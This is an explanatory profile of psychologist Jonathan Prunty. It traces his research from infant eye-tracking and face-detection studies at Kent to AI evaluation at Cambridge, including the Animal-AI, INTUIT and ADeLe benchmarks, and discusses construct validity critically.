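# Jonathan Prunty: from infant and face-perception research to AI evaluation at Cambridge

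## Training and research on human perception at Kent

Jonathan Prunty is a psychologist who designs tests of what AI systems can do. They are a Research Associate at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), where they work in the Kinds of Intelligence programme, which studies AI alongside human and animal cognition. They came to Cambridge from the University of Kent, where they wrote a doctorate on how infants look at faces, studied how adults find faces in a cluttered scene, and worked on the economics of social care.

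Prunty's early work and present job share a difficulty in interpreting results. An infant cannot explain what it knows, so researchers infer it from where the infant looks, and developmental psychologists have argued for decades about how much they can conclude from this. People who test AI systems have a related disagreement about what a good score means. Prunty's Cambridge papers include INTUIT, a test of intuitive reasoning for humans and language models (AI systems that produce text in reply to a prompt). The profile *Jonathan Prunty*, on the website of the university's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), lists developmental psychology among the perspectives that Prunty brings to the study of intelligence.

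Prunty has a BSc in cognitive science, an MSc in neuroscience and a PhD from Kent. CFI doesn't say where Prunty took the BSc or the MSc, and Cambridge's own pages give different subjects for the PhD. CFI and CHIA both call it developmental psychology, but *Dr Jonathan Prunty*, a profile on the university's online teaching platform, Cambridge Advance Online, has "PhD in Cognitive Neuropsychology". Kent's repository lists the thesis, *Developing Methodological Tools for Ecologically-valid Infant Eye-Tracking Research* (September 2019), under the School of Psychology, with David Kelly as advisor, and doesn't specify a branch of the subject. "Developmental psychology" is the better description, because the experiments are on infants of six, nine and twelve months, and nothing in the abstract or chapter list concerns brain injury or brain recording, which most readers would expect from "neuropsychology".

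### Measuring attention and arousal in infants

Six-month-olds cannot follow instructions or answer questions, but where they look is not random. The psychologist Robert Fantz turned this into a research method in the 1950s and 1960s, as Prunty recounts in the thesis. Fantz placed infants in a "looking chamber" with two patterns overhead and watched through a peephole to see which pattern their eyes reflected. If infants consistently look at one pattern more than the other, they must be able to tell the two apart. Newborns preferred complex patterns to simple ones, and face-like patterns in particular. When infants have no initial preference, a researcher can create one by showing them the same picture until they lose interest and then pairing it with a new picture. Infants who look longer at the new one have noticed the difference.

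Eye trackers use the same principle with far better resolution. The model Prunty used records eye position 500 times a second, with an average error of less than 5 mm on a picture 60 cm away. Fantz could tell which picture an infant was looking at, but a researcher with this tracker can tell whether the infant is looking at the eyes or the mouth, and when the gaze moves from one to the other. The tracker also records pupil size, which increases when a person is interested or aroused. Infants do not control this, so pupil size can reveal a reaction that does not show in the face or voice.

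These measures are harder to interpret than to take. A well-known case in the thesis is the "drawbridge" experiment of Renée Baillargeon and colleagues in the 1980s. Infants watched a flat screen swing through 180 degrees, and then the experimenters put a cube behind it. In one version the screen stopped when it met the cube, and in the other it continued through the space where the cube stood. Infants looked longer at the impossible version, which suggested that they already knew that hidden objects continue to exist and that solid things cannot pass through each other. Later experimenters found a simpler explanation, which is that infants who have not yet lost interest in the swinging screen look longer at the full swing because it is familiar.

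The debate concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If the infants were responding to a familiar movement, the drawbridge test was a poor measure of what they knew about objects, no matter how reliably they produced the result. Prunty wrote in 2019 that psychologists had yet to settle the debate.

The thesis concentrates on a related problem, ecological validity, which is whether behaviour in the laboratory represents the everyday behaviour the researcher wants to explain. Urie Bronfenbrenner complained in 1977 that developmental psychology had become a science of "the strange behaviour of children in strange situations with strange adults". Prunty similarly objects that most studies of how infants deal with facial expressions or race had shown them still pictures, whereas the faces in an infant's life move and respond.

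Prunty addressed this with a procedure called the Gaze-Contingent Social Interaction paradigm. An actor's face appears on the screen with a neutral expression. When the eye tracker detects the infant looking inside an invisible box around the actor's eyes, the actor responds by smiling, frowning or doing something else. Earlier research suggests that this may make the laboratory more like everyday life, since infants smile and vocalise at responsive video about as often as they do with a person in the room.

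Videos of faces produce messier data than photographs. A researcher can measure how long infants look at the mouth in a photograph by drawing one box around it and adding up the looking time. In a video the mouth moves, so Prunty used areas of interest that move with the face, along with heatmaps of where infants looked and analyses of how their looking changed from moment to moment. Infants scanned moving faces differently from still ones. Prunty took this as a reason to ask whether findings from still pictures carry over to the world outside. The question is reasonable, but comparing photographs and videos on a screen cannot answer it.

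Part of the doctorate became a paper on whether infants respond to the emotion in a face as well as telling expressions apart. In *Infants show pupil dilatory responses to happy and angry facial expressions*, Prunty, Keemink and Kelly (2021) measured the pupils of 146 infants aged six, nine and twelve months. In silent three-second videos, six actors went from a neutral face to the height of each of the six expressions that some theorists regard as basic: happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, anger and disgust. Of the infants, 98 saw the videos in the gaze-contingent set-up and 48 saw stills from them. Each infant had 18 trials, two for every expression and six with a neutral face.

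The neutral faces served as a control condition, a version of the task that differs only in what is being tested. The same actors, in the same black T-shirts against the same green background, blinked and moved their heads naturally but showed no emotion. Any extra widening of the pupil for a happy face should then come from the happiness. The experimenters also had to rule out the effect of light, because a change in brightness can alter pupil size by over 100 per cent, while a psychological cause can alter it by about 20 per cent. They kept the lighting in the room constant, measured the brightness of every stimulus and adjusted for it in the analysis.

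Pupils widened more for the moving faces than for the still ones. Among the moving faces, only happy and angry ones produced wider pupils than neutral ones, and both effects remained after correction for brightness. Prunty and colleagues had expected fear to have an effect too. They concluded that sensitivity to the emotional content of all six expressions may not fully emerge until later in development.

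That conclusion is tentative, partly because a weak response to sadness or disgust would be easy to miss with only two trials per expression. The result also seems to have changed between the thesis and the journal article. In 2019 Prunty listed a paper in preparation from the same chapter whose title reported sensitivity to "happy and fear faces only". Happiness appears in both versions, but the finding about which negative expression infants respond to looks less secure. Pupils also widen with both pleasant and unpleasant excitement, so even the firmer result for happiness shows only that smiles aroused the infants, not how they interpreted them.

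In a second infant study, *Caucasian Infants’ Attentional Orienting to Own- and Other-Race Faces*, Prunty, Jackson and colleagues (2020) tested whether a face's race affects how quickly infants find it. Earlier work had shown that newborns have no preference for faces of any race, that infants prefer faces of their own race by three months, and that by nine months they tend to look longer at faces of other races. The researchers tested 172 white infants in Kent, of whom 50 were six months old, 73 were nine months and 49 were twelve months. In the 2011 census, 92.7 per cent of people in the county described themselves as white.

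Each infant saw 16 photographs of complicated indoor scenes for five seconds apiece. The experimenters had pasted a face into each one, eight black and eight white, without a body and in an unexpected place, so that infants could not find the face by following a neck and shoulders up to it. They then took three measurements:

- capture, the time an infant took to reach the face
- holding, the share of the remaining time it spent on the face once it had got there
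- detection, whether its very first eye movement landed on the face

The race of a face made no difference to whether it captured infants' attention, but it clearly affected how long they looked, with infants of all ages looking longer at the black faces. The evidence that race affected detection was weaker. First looks landed on white faces in 34.5 per cent of trials and on black faces in 31.25 per cent, both far above the 5.58 per cent expected by chance. The difference between them only just reached statistical significance, and it disappeared in a second analysis that compared the pictures and allowed for each face's distance from the centre. Age mattered more. Six-month-olds were slower to reach the faces than the older infants and looked at them for less time. A check of brightness and contrast found that neither set of faces was more conspicuous.

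Prunty and colleagues interpret these results using a two-stage theory of face processing, in which a fast, crude system below the cortex draws the eyes towards anything laid out roughly like a face, and a slower cortical system then handles preference and recognition. If the theory is right, race should affect the slower system, which learns from experience, but not the fast one. The capture and holding results fit this prediction well, but they do not prove the theory, because the experiment measured eye movements rather than brain activity. And because the infants were all white and saw only black and white faces, the experiment cannot separate a general effect of unfamiliar race from an effect of the sixteen pictures used.

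### How adults find a face in a scene

After the doctorate, Prunty moved from infants to adults but continued to study how people find faces. In *How do humans detect faces?* (2020), the University of Kent said psychologists had neglected this process for over 30 years, leaving most of the work to computer scientists. The Leverhulme Trust gave Markus Bindemann at Kent and Rob Jenkins at the University of York a £249,000 grant to study it between October 2019 and September 2022. Prunty worked with them and with Rana Qarooni, also at York. The group's papers cover capacity limits in face detection, differences between ingroup and outgroup faces, and the template, which was the grant's central idea.

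A cognitive template is a stored mental pattern that the visual system compares with what the eye sees. If the match is good enough, the person sees a face. The template has to match faces that vary widely in age, sex, ethnicity and size, without also matching things that aren't faces. Prunty, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *A cognitive template for human face detection*, proposed that the template is an average of the faces a person has seen. Averaging removes what is peculiar to one face, such as its lighting or hairstyle, and keeps what faces have in common. Psychologists already had evidence that a similar process works for recognising individuals, because an average of many photographs of one person can be easier to recognise than any single photograph.

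The first three of the paper's seven experiments tested how many faces it takes to make a stable average. Volunteers saw pairs of averages, each blended from a different set of computer-generated faces, and judged whether the two pictures showed the same person. They said "same" less than 20 per cent of the time when each average blended two faces, and more than 60 per cent of the time when it blended 20. Adding more faces made little difference. An adult knows about 5,000 faces, so a template that needs only 20 could form early in life. That would fit with the Kent infants, who were already finding faces in complicated scenes at six months.

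Experiment 4 is the main test. Eighty adults, half of them women, looked at 288 photographs of places such as offices, shops and playgrounds, and pressed one key if there was a face and another if there was not. Half of the scenes contained a face, which was either that of a single computer-generated individual or an average of 40 faces. Nobody can observe the template directly, but if it is an average, an average face should match it more closely than an individual face does, and people should find it more easily.

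People found the average faces slightly faster than the individual faces (650 milliseconds against 663) and were right slightly more often (96.86 per cent of the time against 95.85). Both differences were statistically significant.

The researchers tested several other explanations for the 13-millisecond gap. Average faces look alike, so people might have got used to them over the session, but the advantage was no larger at the end than at the beginning. Average faces might also have stood out more from the background, but individual faces stood out more on a standard computer measure of visual saliency. In Experiment 5 the researchers halved the size of the faces and tested another 80 people. The advantage in accuracy returned (90.05 per cent against 88.56), but the difference in speed was no longer significant. The researchers had registered their plans in advance for the experiments on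 averaging but not for these two, which matters somewhat when the effects are this small.

In the last two experiments, a simple program replaced the human observer. It moved a template picture across a scene and picked the region that matched best. When the scenes contained large faces, the program was right 80.85 per cent of the time with an average face as its template and 62.73 per cent with an individual face. An average therefore makes a good template, at least for this kind of matching, though the program was not presented as a model of how the brain finds faces. Averages made from one demographic group were poor at finding faces from another, which suggests that people who grow up among similar faces might be worse at noticing different ones.

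The simulation also makes the human result harder to interpret. The program found average faces more often than individual faces, whether its template was an average or one particular person's face. An average template would produce the small advantage people showed with average faces, but a set of individual templates would produce roughly the same advantage. With large faces, the program's advantage was greater when the template was an average, which favours the view that people use an average template. With small faces, there was no reliable difference of that kind. The paper makes a good case that an average template would work and would be quick to acquire, but a weaker case that people have one.

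The authors credit Prunty with the analysis, the investigation and the first draft, and Prunty, Jenkins and Bindemann jointly with the idea. By the time the paper came out in May 2024, Prunty had a CFI affiliation. Another paper from the collaboration, *Face detection in contextual scenes* (Prunty, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024), examined whether setting affects the perception of faces in the same way as it does objects, which people find faster and more accurately in a setting where they expect them.

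### Social care economics

Prunty's other postdoctoral post at Kent was in health and social care economics, and two papers from the university's Personal Social Services Research Unit came out in 2025, after the move to Cambridge. In *Association Between Digital Front Doors and Social Care Use for Community-Dwelling Adults*, Zhang, Prunty and colleagues (2025) studied the websites through which people in England ask their local authority for care. Among 147 authorities, the 27 offering "easy-read" information (plain language, large type, pictures) had higher rates of ongoing low-level support, such as community alarms, but no significant difference in short-term or long-term care. The data covered only one year, so the study cannot show that the websites caused the difference. In *Effect of strengths-based care*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a stronger design to study community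 led support, a programme in which social workers consider what people can do and whom they can call on before turning to formal services. Their difference-in-difference analysis compared changes over time in places that adopted the programme with changes in places that did not, using data on people over 65 in 149 local authorities between 2016 and 2022. After adoption, the share of requests that led to publicly funded care fell by about ten percentage points, while spending on long-term care did not change significantly. The share of care reviews that were planned, rather than prompted by a crisis, rose by eight points under one statistical model, but the rise was not significant under the other. Whether the fall in funded care is a good result depends on what happened to the people who did not get it, and the researchers found little evidence that authorities were directing more of them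 to other help. They note that some of that help may have gone unrecorded, and that general cost-cutting may account for part of the fall.

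## Testing common sense in language models at Cambridge

Prunty had moved to Cambridge by May 2024, when the face-template paper came out, though the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gives no start date. On its staff page, the centre describes Prunty's research as designing new cognitive tests for AI systems to follow "the alignment of AI and human capabilities" in everyday tasks at work. "Alignment" here seems to mean how closely the abilities of AI systems match those of people, though in AI research it often means getting a system to do what people intend.

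Prunty's first two AI studies at CFI were about common sense, which employers take for granted in any adult they hire. It includes intuitive physics, or everyday reasoning about how objects behave, and intuitive psychology, or everyday reasoning about what people believe, want and feel.

Lucy Cheke, the last author of both studies, is a Cambridge psychologist who has tested learning and memory in animals, children and adults, and more recently in AI systems. According to the OECD's speaker profile *Lucy Cheke*, written for a 2022 event, much of her work concerns the pattern of a test-taker's performance rather than the total score. She directed the Kinds of Intelligence programme at the time, but CFI's programme page, *Kinds of intelligence*, now lists Henry Shevlin and John Burden as co-directors.

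### Steering an agent through a simulated arena

Most tests of physical common sense for language models consist of written questions. One well-known benchmark includes the question of whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a rubbish bag or a tin can. In October 2024, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues gave the models tasks to carry out instead, in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*. Prunty is the fourth of six authors, although the University of Cambridge's teaching site lists the paper as "Prunty, J. et al".

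The study used Animal-AI, a simulated 3D arena in which an agent collects green and yellow balls and avoids red ones. Its tasks imitate laboratory experiments on animals. The easiest only require reaching a ball, while harder ones involve steering round walls, remembering a ball that has gone out of sight or using a tool. More than 60 entrants built agents for a competition in this environment in 2019.

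A language model cannot press keys, so the researchers gave it three commands to combine into scripts. "Go" moves the agent forwards or backwards by a number of steps, and "Turn" rotates it by a number of degrees. "Think" has no effect in the arena, but lets the model describe what it sees and plan its next move. For example, the model might write under "Think" that the ball is probably behind it, then turn 180 degrees. The software runs the whole script and returns one new picture with the agent's reward and remaining health, and the model then writes its next script. The model has access to everything it has seen and done in the current task, but nothing from earlier tasks.

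Mecattaf and colleagues used 40 tasks, four from each of ten difficulty levels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each had three attempts at every task. The researchers compared the models with the ten best agents from the competition and with 59 children aged 6 to 10, who had played the same 40 tasks in an earlier study.

The models completed some of the tasks in the first two levels and very few after that. They never did better than the competition agents, and they did worse than the children at every level. The gap is less clear at levels 4, 5, 9 and 10, where the models scored close to zero but the middle half of the children's scores overlapped with theirs, so quite a few children evidently found those levels hard too.

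The children had watched a two-minute video about the game before playing, but the models had not, so in a second experiment the researchers gave the models a worked example of a simple level, with pictures, and tested them again on levels 1 to 3. GPT-4o improved on two of the levels, Gemini got worse on two, and Claude got worse on one and better on another. Each model had only 12 attempts per level, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

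Mecattaf and colleagues concluded that the models may lack physical common sense that children have. They also acknowledge that the set-up disadvantaged the models in ways that have little to do with common sense. A model that turned 180 degrees got no picture of a ball it passed during the turn. Models often missed the ball narrowly and had to turn round and try again, whereas the children and the competition agents could correct their course continuously. To save money, the researchers allowed the models at most 30 scripts per task, while the children had only a time limit. The children could also improve over the 40 tasks.

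A low score could mean that a model did not understand that hidden objects still exist, or that it understood this but steered badly. Prunty had encountered the same problem, construct validity, in research on infants. The study is good evidence that the chatbots of 2024 were poor at Animal-AI, but much weaker evidence of what they understood about objects.

### INTUIT and its matched stories

Prunty's next AI study went back to written questions, which language models handle well and which involve no steering. But Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues (2025) write in *INTUIT* that the big common-sense benchmarks tend to be noisy, because their makers collect items from paid volunteers, websites or language models. Psychologists write more careful tests but publish them, so the questions may be in the models' training data. A model can also get the right answer from a superficial pattern in the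 wording.

INTUIT, the "INtuitive Theory Use and Inference Test", is meant to combine the care of a psychologist's test with the scale of a benchmark. Specialists wrote the story templates offline, without help from language models. A program called VIGNET then generated versions of each story with different names, places and objects, so a model is unlikely to have seen any particular version before. Each story ends in a question with four possible answers.

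In one story, someone drops a glass ornament in the test condition and puts it down gently in the control condition. To answer correctly, the reader has to infer that the dropped ornament falls and breaks, which the story does not state. Everything else is the same in both conditions, including the four possible answers and the fact that glass is fragile. A model that picks "it breaks" because the story mentions glass will get the test condition right but the control condition wrong. Prunty's infant study used neutral faces as a similar control.

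VIGNET can also make the inference easier or harder by adding a sentence. At level 0, the added sentence states that the ornament is very fragile. Level 2 adds nothing, and level 3 adds a distraction, such as a passing thought about needing a new saucepan. If the test works, scores should fall from level 0 to level 3.

Some of the stories require two inferences at once. In the ornament story, VIGNET can change the ornament's value, which affects how people react but not whether the ornament breaks. Each of the four answers is a different combination of whether the ornament breaks and whether someone is upset.

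A model could fail such a question because it failed to follow the story or lacked background knowledge, such as the fact that glass breaks. INTUIT therefore includes prerequisite questions on comprehension (which object was mentioned in the story?) and on background knowledge (which objects are fragile?). It also includes questions that cannot be answered from the story, such as when a character's birthday is, to test whether the model identifies them as unanswerable.

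VIGNET produced 12 questions from each of 24 story templates: six on prerequisites, two on single inferences and four on double inferences. With four levels and five sets of names and objects, this gave 5,760 items (24 × 12 × 4 × 5). Because all the items come from the same 24 stories, the results for any one type of inference depend on rather few situations.

Prunty and colleagues ran the whole battery on four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini. They ran it five times on each of the first three and once on o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. They also recruited 147 people online, of whom 53 answered single-inference questions and 94 answered double-inference questions. The consulting company Accenture supported the research.

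### What people and models got right

On single inferences with no added sentence, people were right about 86 per cent of the time in the control condition and 84 per cent in the test condition, which was not a significant difference. Adding up the published coefficients in the same way gives 84 and 79 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini had the steepest drop, from 77 to 63 per cent. As expected, the added sentences raised scores by about five points at level 0 and lowered them by about two at level 3.

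These averages obscure differences between types of inference. All four models scored 10 to 28 points lower than people on questions about what an object is for and what a person intends, but 7 to 15 points higher on questions about feelings.

People do less well when a question requires two inferences. The table shows the estimated percentage of correct answers with no added sentence, again calculated from the published coefficients. For example, the estimate for GPT-4o with both inferences starts with the human control score of 70, adds 12 for GPT-4o's advantage there, then subtracts 18 for the drop in people's scores with two inferences and 9 for GPT-4o's additional drop. The result is 55%, compared with 25% for guessing.

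| | Control | Primary inference only | Secondary inference only | Both inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 70 | 61 | 64 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 60 | 61 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70 | 58 | 30 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62 | 60 | 37 | 53 |
| o3-mini | 71 | 72 | 37 | 45 |

Prunty and colleagues conclude that people generally outperform the models, which is true of the single inferences, but on the double ones GPT-4o did at least as well as people overall. The researchers note that its advantage came mainly from the control questions, and that people may have missed small details in the text, such as whether someone was watching or looking away. This is plausible, but if people lost marks by skimming, their scores reflect how carefully they read as well as their common sense.

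The three smaller models did very badly when only the secondary inference applied, and GPT-4o-mini was barely above guessing. The paper does not explain why. One possible explanation is that the outcome is odd. In the ornament story, the ornament would survive and someone would be upset anyway. A model that predicts people will be upset only about broken things would get this wrong, and I would not call that a lack of common sense. However, people scored 64 per cent, so the stories must contain enough information for most readers.

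All four models scored 96 per cent on the prerequisite questions about comprehension, but GPT-4o, the largest of them, scored only 59 per cent on those about background knowledge, against 77 for o3-mini. Prunty and colleagues included the prerequisite questions partly to catch a model that does well on the main task without the knowledge it should need, and GPT-4o fits that description. It may have reached the answers some other way, or the knowledge questions may be flawed. Human scores would have helped to settle this, but the researchers left the prerequisite questions out of the human version because they assumed they were too easy for adults.

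A follow-up experiment tested whether messy text would lower the GPT models' scores. At the highest setting, GPT-4o's score fell by about one point with extra spaces, five with random capitals and six with spelling mistakes. The two smaller GPT models lost a further 11 points with the capitals. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that most studies report accuracy on a benchmark and never check this kind of robustness, so INTUIT does better than most here. But the experiment didn't test people on the messy versions, and random capitals might slow them down too.

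### The objection to human tests

INTUIT adapts a kind of story that psychologists wrote for people, and some researchers think AI evaluation should not start from such material. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, first circulated in 2025, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare using human tests on AI to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean it had died.

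They argue that a psychological test is developed for a particular population. Its makers try questions on that population, keep the ones whose answers vary together in the expected way, and work out what a score means for people like those they tested. A language model does not belong to that population. The trait being measured may not apply to one either, because psychologists defined it by observing creatures with bodies and social lives.

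This can go wrong with personality tests. On a scale of 1 to 5, average human scores usually fall near the middle. These tests also word some questions in reverse, so that agreeing lowers the score. A model that gives the same answer to every question will therefore also score near the middle and appear humanlike.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to check for measurement invariance before they compare people with models. A test has this property if test-takers with the same level of the trait it measures have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. A maths test full of long word problems would lack it if some of the children taking the test were still learning the language, because they would score lower than fluent speakers who are equally good at maths.

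INTUIT is less exposed to this than a personality test. Its questions have right answers, and a model cannot do well by repeating itself or by ignoring the detail that changes between conditions. VIGNET also uses a method that Sühr and colleagues recommend, in which a researcher alters one feature of a question and puts it to the same model again. This is difficult with people, because they remember the first version.

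The matched conditions do not establish measurement invariance, however, and Prunty and colleagues do not report a test of it. Compared with people, models did relatively poorly on questions about intentions and relatively well on questions about feelings. This could be a real difference in ability, which INTUIT is meant to detect, or the same questions could be measuring different things in people and in models. Accuracy alone cannot show which. INTUIT supports the claim that a model makes, or fails to make, a particular inference in a short story, but calling this intuitive physics or psychology in the human sense requires more evidence.

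AI evaluation can also borrow the statistical methods of human testing without its questions. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* recommends estimating the properties of each test item and then choosing items to suit each model, as adaptive exams do for people. Sühr and colleagues also want to use methods from psychometrics, so the two positions conflict less than their titles suggest.

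### Newer results from 2026

Prunty's team accepts part of the objection. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues wrote in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) that human tests often suit AI systems badly, and that a model may pass a test of reasoning about other minds by matching it to similar items in its training data. They still think a test can be valid for both people and AI, and cite INTUIT as an example. But specialists have to build such tests by hand, which the team considers too slow for companies that need to assess many systems.

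They instead reused existing benchmarks, including 995 items from INTUIT, in a battery of about 19,500 questions. They used it to estimate an ability profile for each of six models from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is much newer than any model in the two earlier studies. Social cognition was among the strongest abilities in all six. Object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, was among the weakest, along with instrumental reasoning, which includes reasoning about causes and about what objects can be used for. The models correctly answered 65 per cent of the questions involving social cognition and 46 per cent of those involving object permanence.

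This broadly agrees with INTUIT's finding that models struggled with the function of objects, and suggests that newer models had not fully overcome the weakness. The comparison between social and physical reasoning is rough, because Prunty and colleagues rated difficulty separately for each ability, so a question rated hard for objects may not be as hard as one rated hard for people. The battery was also mostly text, and the models took it without tools or external memory, which could help them keep track of objects in practical use. No people took the battery, so it cannot show whether the models have caught up with the 147 volunteers who took INTUIT.

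## The general scales project and Prunty's present role

The specialists who wrote INTUIT's stories decided in advance which inference each question would require. Most benchmark questions have no such labels, and there are too many for psychologists to rewrite. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, which Prunty co-authored with 25 others, describes a way to label existing questions instead. The method is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". The paper came out as a preprint in March 2025 and was published in *Nature* on 1 April 2026 (volume 652, pages 58–67).

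ADeLe is meant to address a weakness of average scores, which Prunty and colleagues illustrate with a high jumper who has cleared 85 per cent of attempts. That figure is little use for predicting the next jump unless you also know how high the bar was. If you know the athlete can clear at most two metres, you can be confident they will fail at three. ADeLe estimates how much each question in a benchmark demands of several abilities, and then the level of demand each language model can meet for each ability.

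### The authors

Lexin Zhou is the first author, Prunty is tenth, and José Hernández-Orallo is last. Prunty's University of Cambridge teaching profile, on Cambridge Advance Online, lists this paper, too, as "Prunty, J. et al". Hernández-Orallo's profile on the same site lists it as "Hernández-Orallo, J. et al", so the site apparently names the profile's subject first, regardless of author order.

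The institutions also credit the work differently. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) calls the study "led by the University of Cambridge", but Microsoft's *ADeLe* credits Microsoft researchers working with Princeton and the Universitat Politècnica de València and does not mention Cambridge. Neither describes Prunty's part in the work.

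Zhou, who works in Princeton's computer science department, was also first author of a 2024 *Nature* paper with Hernández-Orallo and others on why larger language models can be less reliable. The study used simple tasks with measurable difficulty, such as addition and anagrams.

Hernández-Orallo is Director of Research at CFI and a professor in Valencia, where he is on partial leave. He has a doctorate in logic and the philosophy of science. His book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) is about evaluating natural and artificial intelligence together. He sits on the scientific panel of the EU AI Office.

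### From questions to ability profiles

ADeLe starts with 18 rubrics, or scoring guides, set out on CFI's project website, *ADeLe v1.0*. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, including attention, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other minds. Five cover types of knowledge, from everyday facts to formal sciences such as mathematics. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

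Each rubric rates a question's demand level for one ability from 0 to 5. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*, an account of the preprint, gives the example of formal knowledge, on which a simple maths question might score 1 and one that requires advanced expertise might score 5.

A language model then reads each question and applies the rubrics. The team did this for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, which comes to 289,944 ratings according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a later paper that uses the rubrics. About a third of the questions come from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from law to physics. (The table on the project's website gives a total of 16,308, but this looks like a mistake in addition. Its MMLU-Pro rows add up to 5,431, and the table has 5,631.)

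ADeLe uses a language model to rate the difficulty of tests for language models, which may seem circular. Prunty and colleagues, who used the same procedure in their workplace study, reply that the rating model only classifies questions, using criteria from human experts, and that language models agree well with experts on this type of task. This is a reasonable answer, but the rating model could still miss what makes a question hard and rate its demands too low. Such mistakes should show up as failures that ADeLe did not predict, so comparing its predictions with actual results partly tests its ratings.

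Next, the researchers give the questions to the models. For each ability, they plot how often a model succeeds at each demand level, using only questions for which that ability is the main demand, because a model might otherwise fail a reasoning question for lack of chemistry knowledge. They fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, and the model's score for the ability is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The chance of success at demand level *d* is 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*))), where *a* is the ability score and *k* is how steeply the curve falls. The 18 scores make up the model's ability profile.

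For example, suppose a model correctly answers 95 per cent of level-1 questions on quantitative reasoning, 85 per cent at level 2, 60 at level 3, 30 at level 4 and 10 at level 5. Its score is about 3.3, the level at which its curve crosses 50 per cent. A hospital wants to know whether the model can work out a drug dose from a patient's weight and kidney function. The question is level 2 for quantitative reasoning, which the model should manage, but level 4 for applied science, which includes medicine and on which the model scores only 2.5. The model will probably get the dose wrong, and its profile suggests that it lacks medical knowledge and that better arithmetic would not help.

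### How well the predictions work

To make predictions, the researchers can train a second program, called an assessor, on the demand levels of past questions and a model's results on them. They tested 15 models. Six were from OpenAI (Babbage-002, Davinci-002, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1), five were Llama models from Meta, and four were Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on that larger model's output.

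Two published descriptions of ADeLe's predictive accuracy are probably too generous. Microsoft reports about 88 per cent for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In a press release from Valencia, AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, the paper's third author, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, puts it at "around 90%" for new tasks. In an essay recommending the method, the ADeLe Team gives a figure of 0.882 for GPT-4o, but this is an AUROC, not the share of predictions that were right. If you pick one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the AUROC is the chance that the assessor gave the first a higher probability of success. An assessor that guessed would score 0.5.

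The 0.882 is also for new questions from tasks the assessor had already seen. The scores were lower when the whole task was new to it:

| Model | New questions, familiar tasks | New questions, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.851 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| o1 | 0.853 | 0.809 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 0.841 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.781 | 0.732 |
| Average of all 15 models | 0.825 | 0.797 |

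The drop is small, which is good evidence that the demand levels contain information about difficulty that carries over between tasks. The assessor did worse on o1, a reasoning model, than on GPT-4o, so I would be cautious about assuming the same results for newer reasoning models. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have come out since the preprint and calls for new versions of the method.

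### What benchmarks measure

The team also used the demand levels to test the construct validity of 14 benchmarks, comparing what each was supposed to measure with what the ratings suggested it measured. For nine of them, the two did not overlap. The nine include questions from the SAT and from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

A benchmark can fail by requiring too many abilities as well as by missing the intended one, so this is less bad than it sounds. Microsoft gives the example of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning that also require specialised knowledge and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), so a model could fail them without being bad at logic. Another benchmark, TimeQA, tests reasoning about time but has only medium-difficulty questions, so it cannot show the difficulty at which weak or strong models start to fail.

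The authors use the same idea to explain why studies disagree about whether language models reason well. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90 per cent on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15 per cent on another, because the second demands much more. The authors conclude that AI can reason, but only up to a point that differs between models. This resolves the disagreement about scores, but someone who thinks that a model gets its answers by matching patterns could accept every number in the profile and still deny that the model is reasoning.

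The profiles also show that newer models are generally better than older ones, but not on every ability. Reasoning models did better than others at logic and abstraction, and at social inferences such as working out what a user wants. Making general-purpose models larger helped less after a certain size.

### Choosing the abilities in advance

Psychologists often work in the other direction. They give many tests to many people and use factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Each group suggests an underlying ability, or factor. The ADeLe Team thinks this is a poor way to identify the abilities of AI systems, for two reasons.

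First, factor analysis can only find abilities on which the test-takers differ. If every model of one generation can do something, or none can, that ability explains none of the differences between their scores, so it does not appear as a factor. This is less of a problem with people, whose abilities have a stable structure, but each new generation of models can change the result. Second, the tests have to cover the full range of abilities. Psychologists took decades to build such a set of tests for people, while AI researchers often use a moderate number of benchmarks, weighted towards maths and reasoning.

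The team points out that earlier studies of language models found one, two or three factors. Hernández-Orallo co-wrote the study that found three. The team argues that so few factors are hard to reconcile with the models' uneven abilities.

These are good reasons not to treat the factors as a permanent description of what AI can do. But choosing the abilities in advance makes the list depend on the researchers' judgement. For their workplace study, Prunty and colleagues drew up a different list of 18 abilities, covering memory, executive control, objects and space, and social and communicative skills. In comparing its list with one from the OECD, the ADeLe team says that the initial choice matters little if researchers then test how well it predicts results. That is fine for prediction, but it is a problem for construct validity, because if several lists predict about equally well, success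 does not show that any of them has identified the right abilities.

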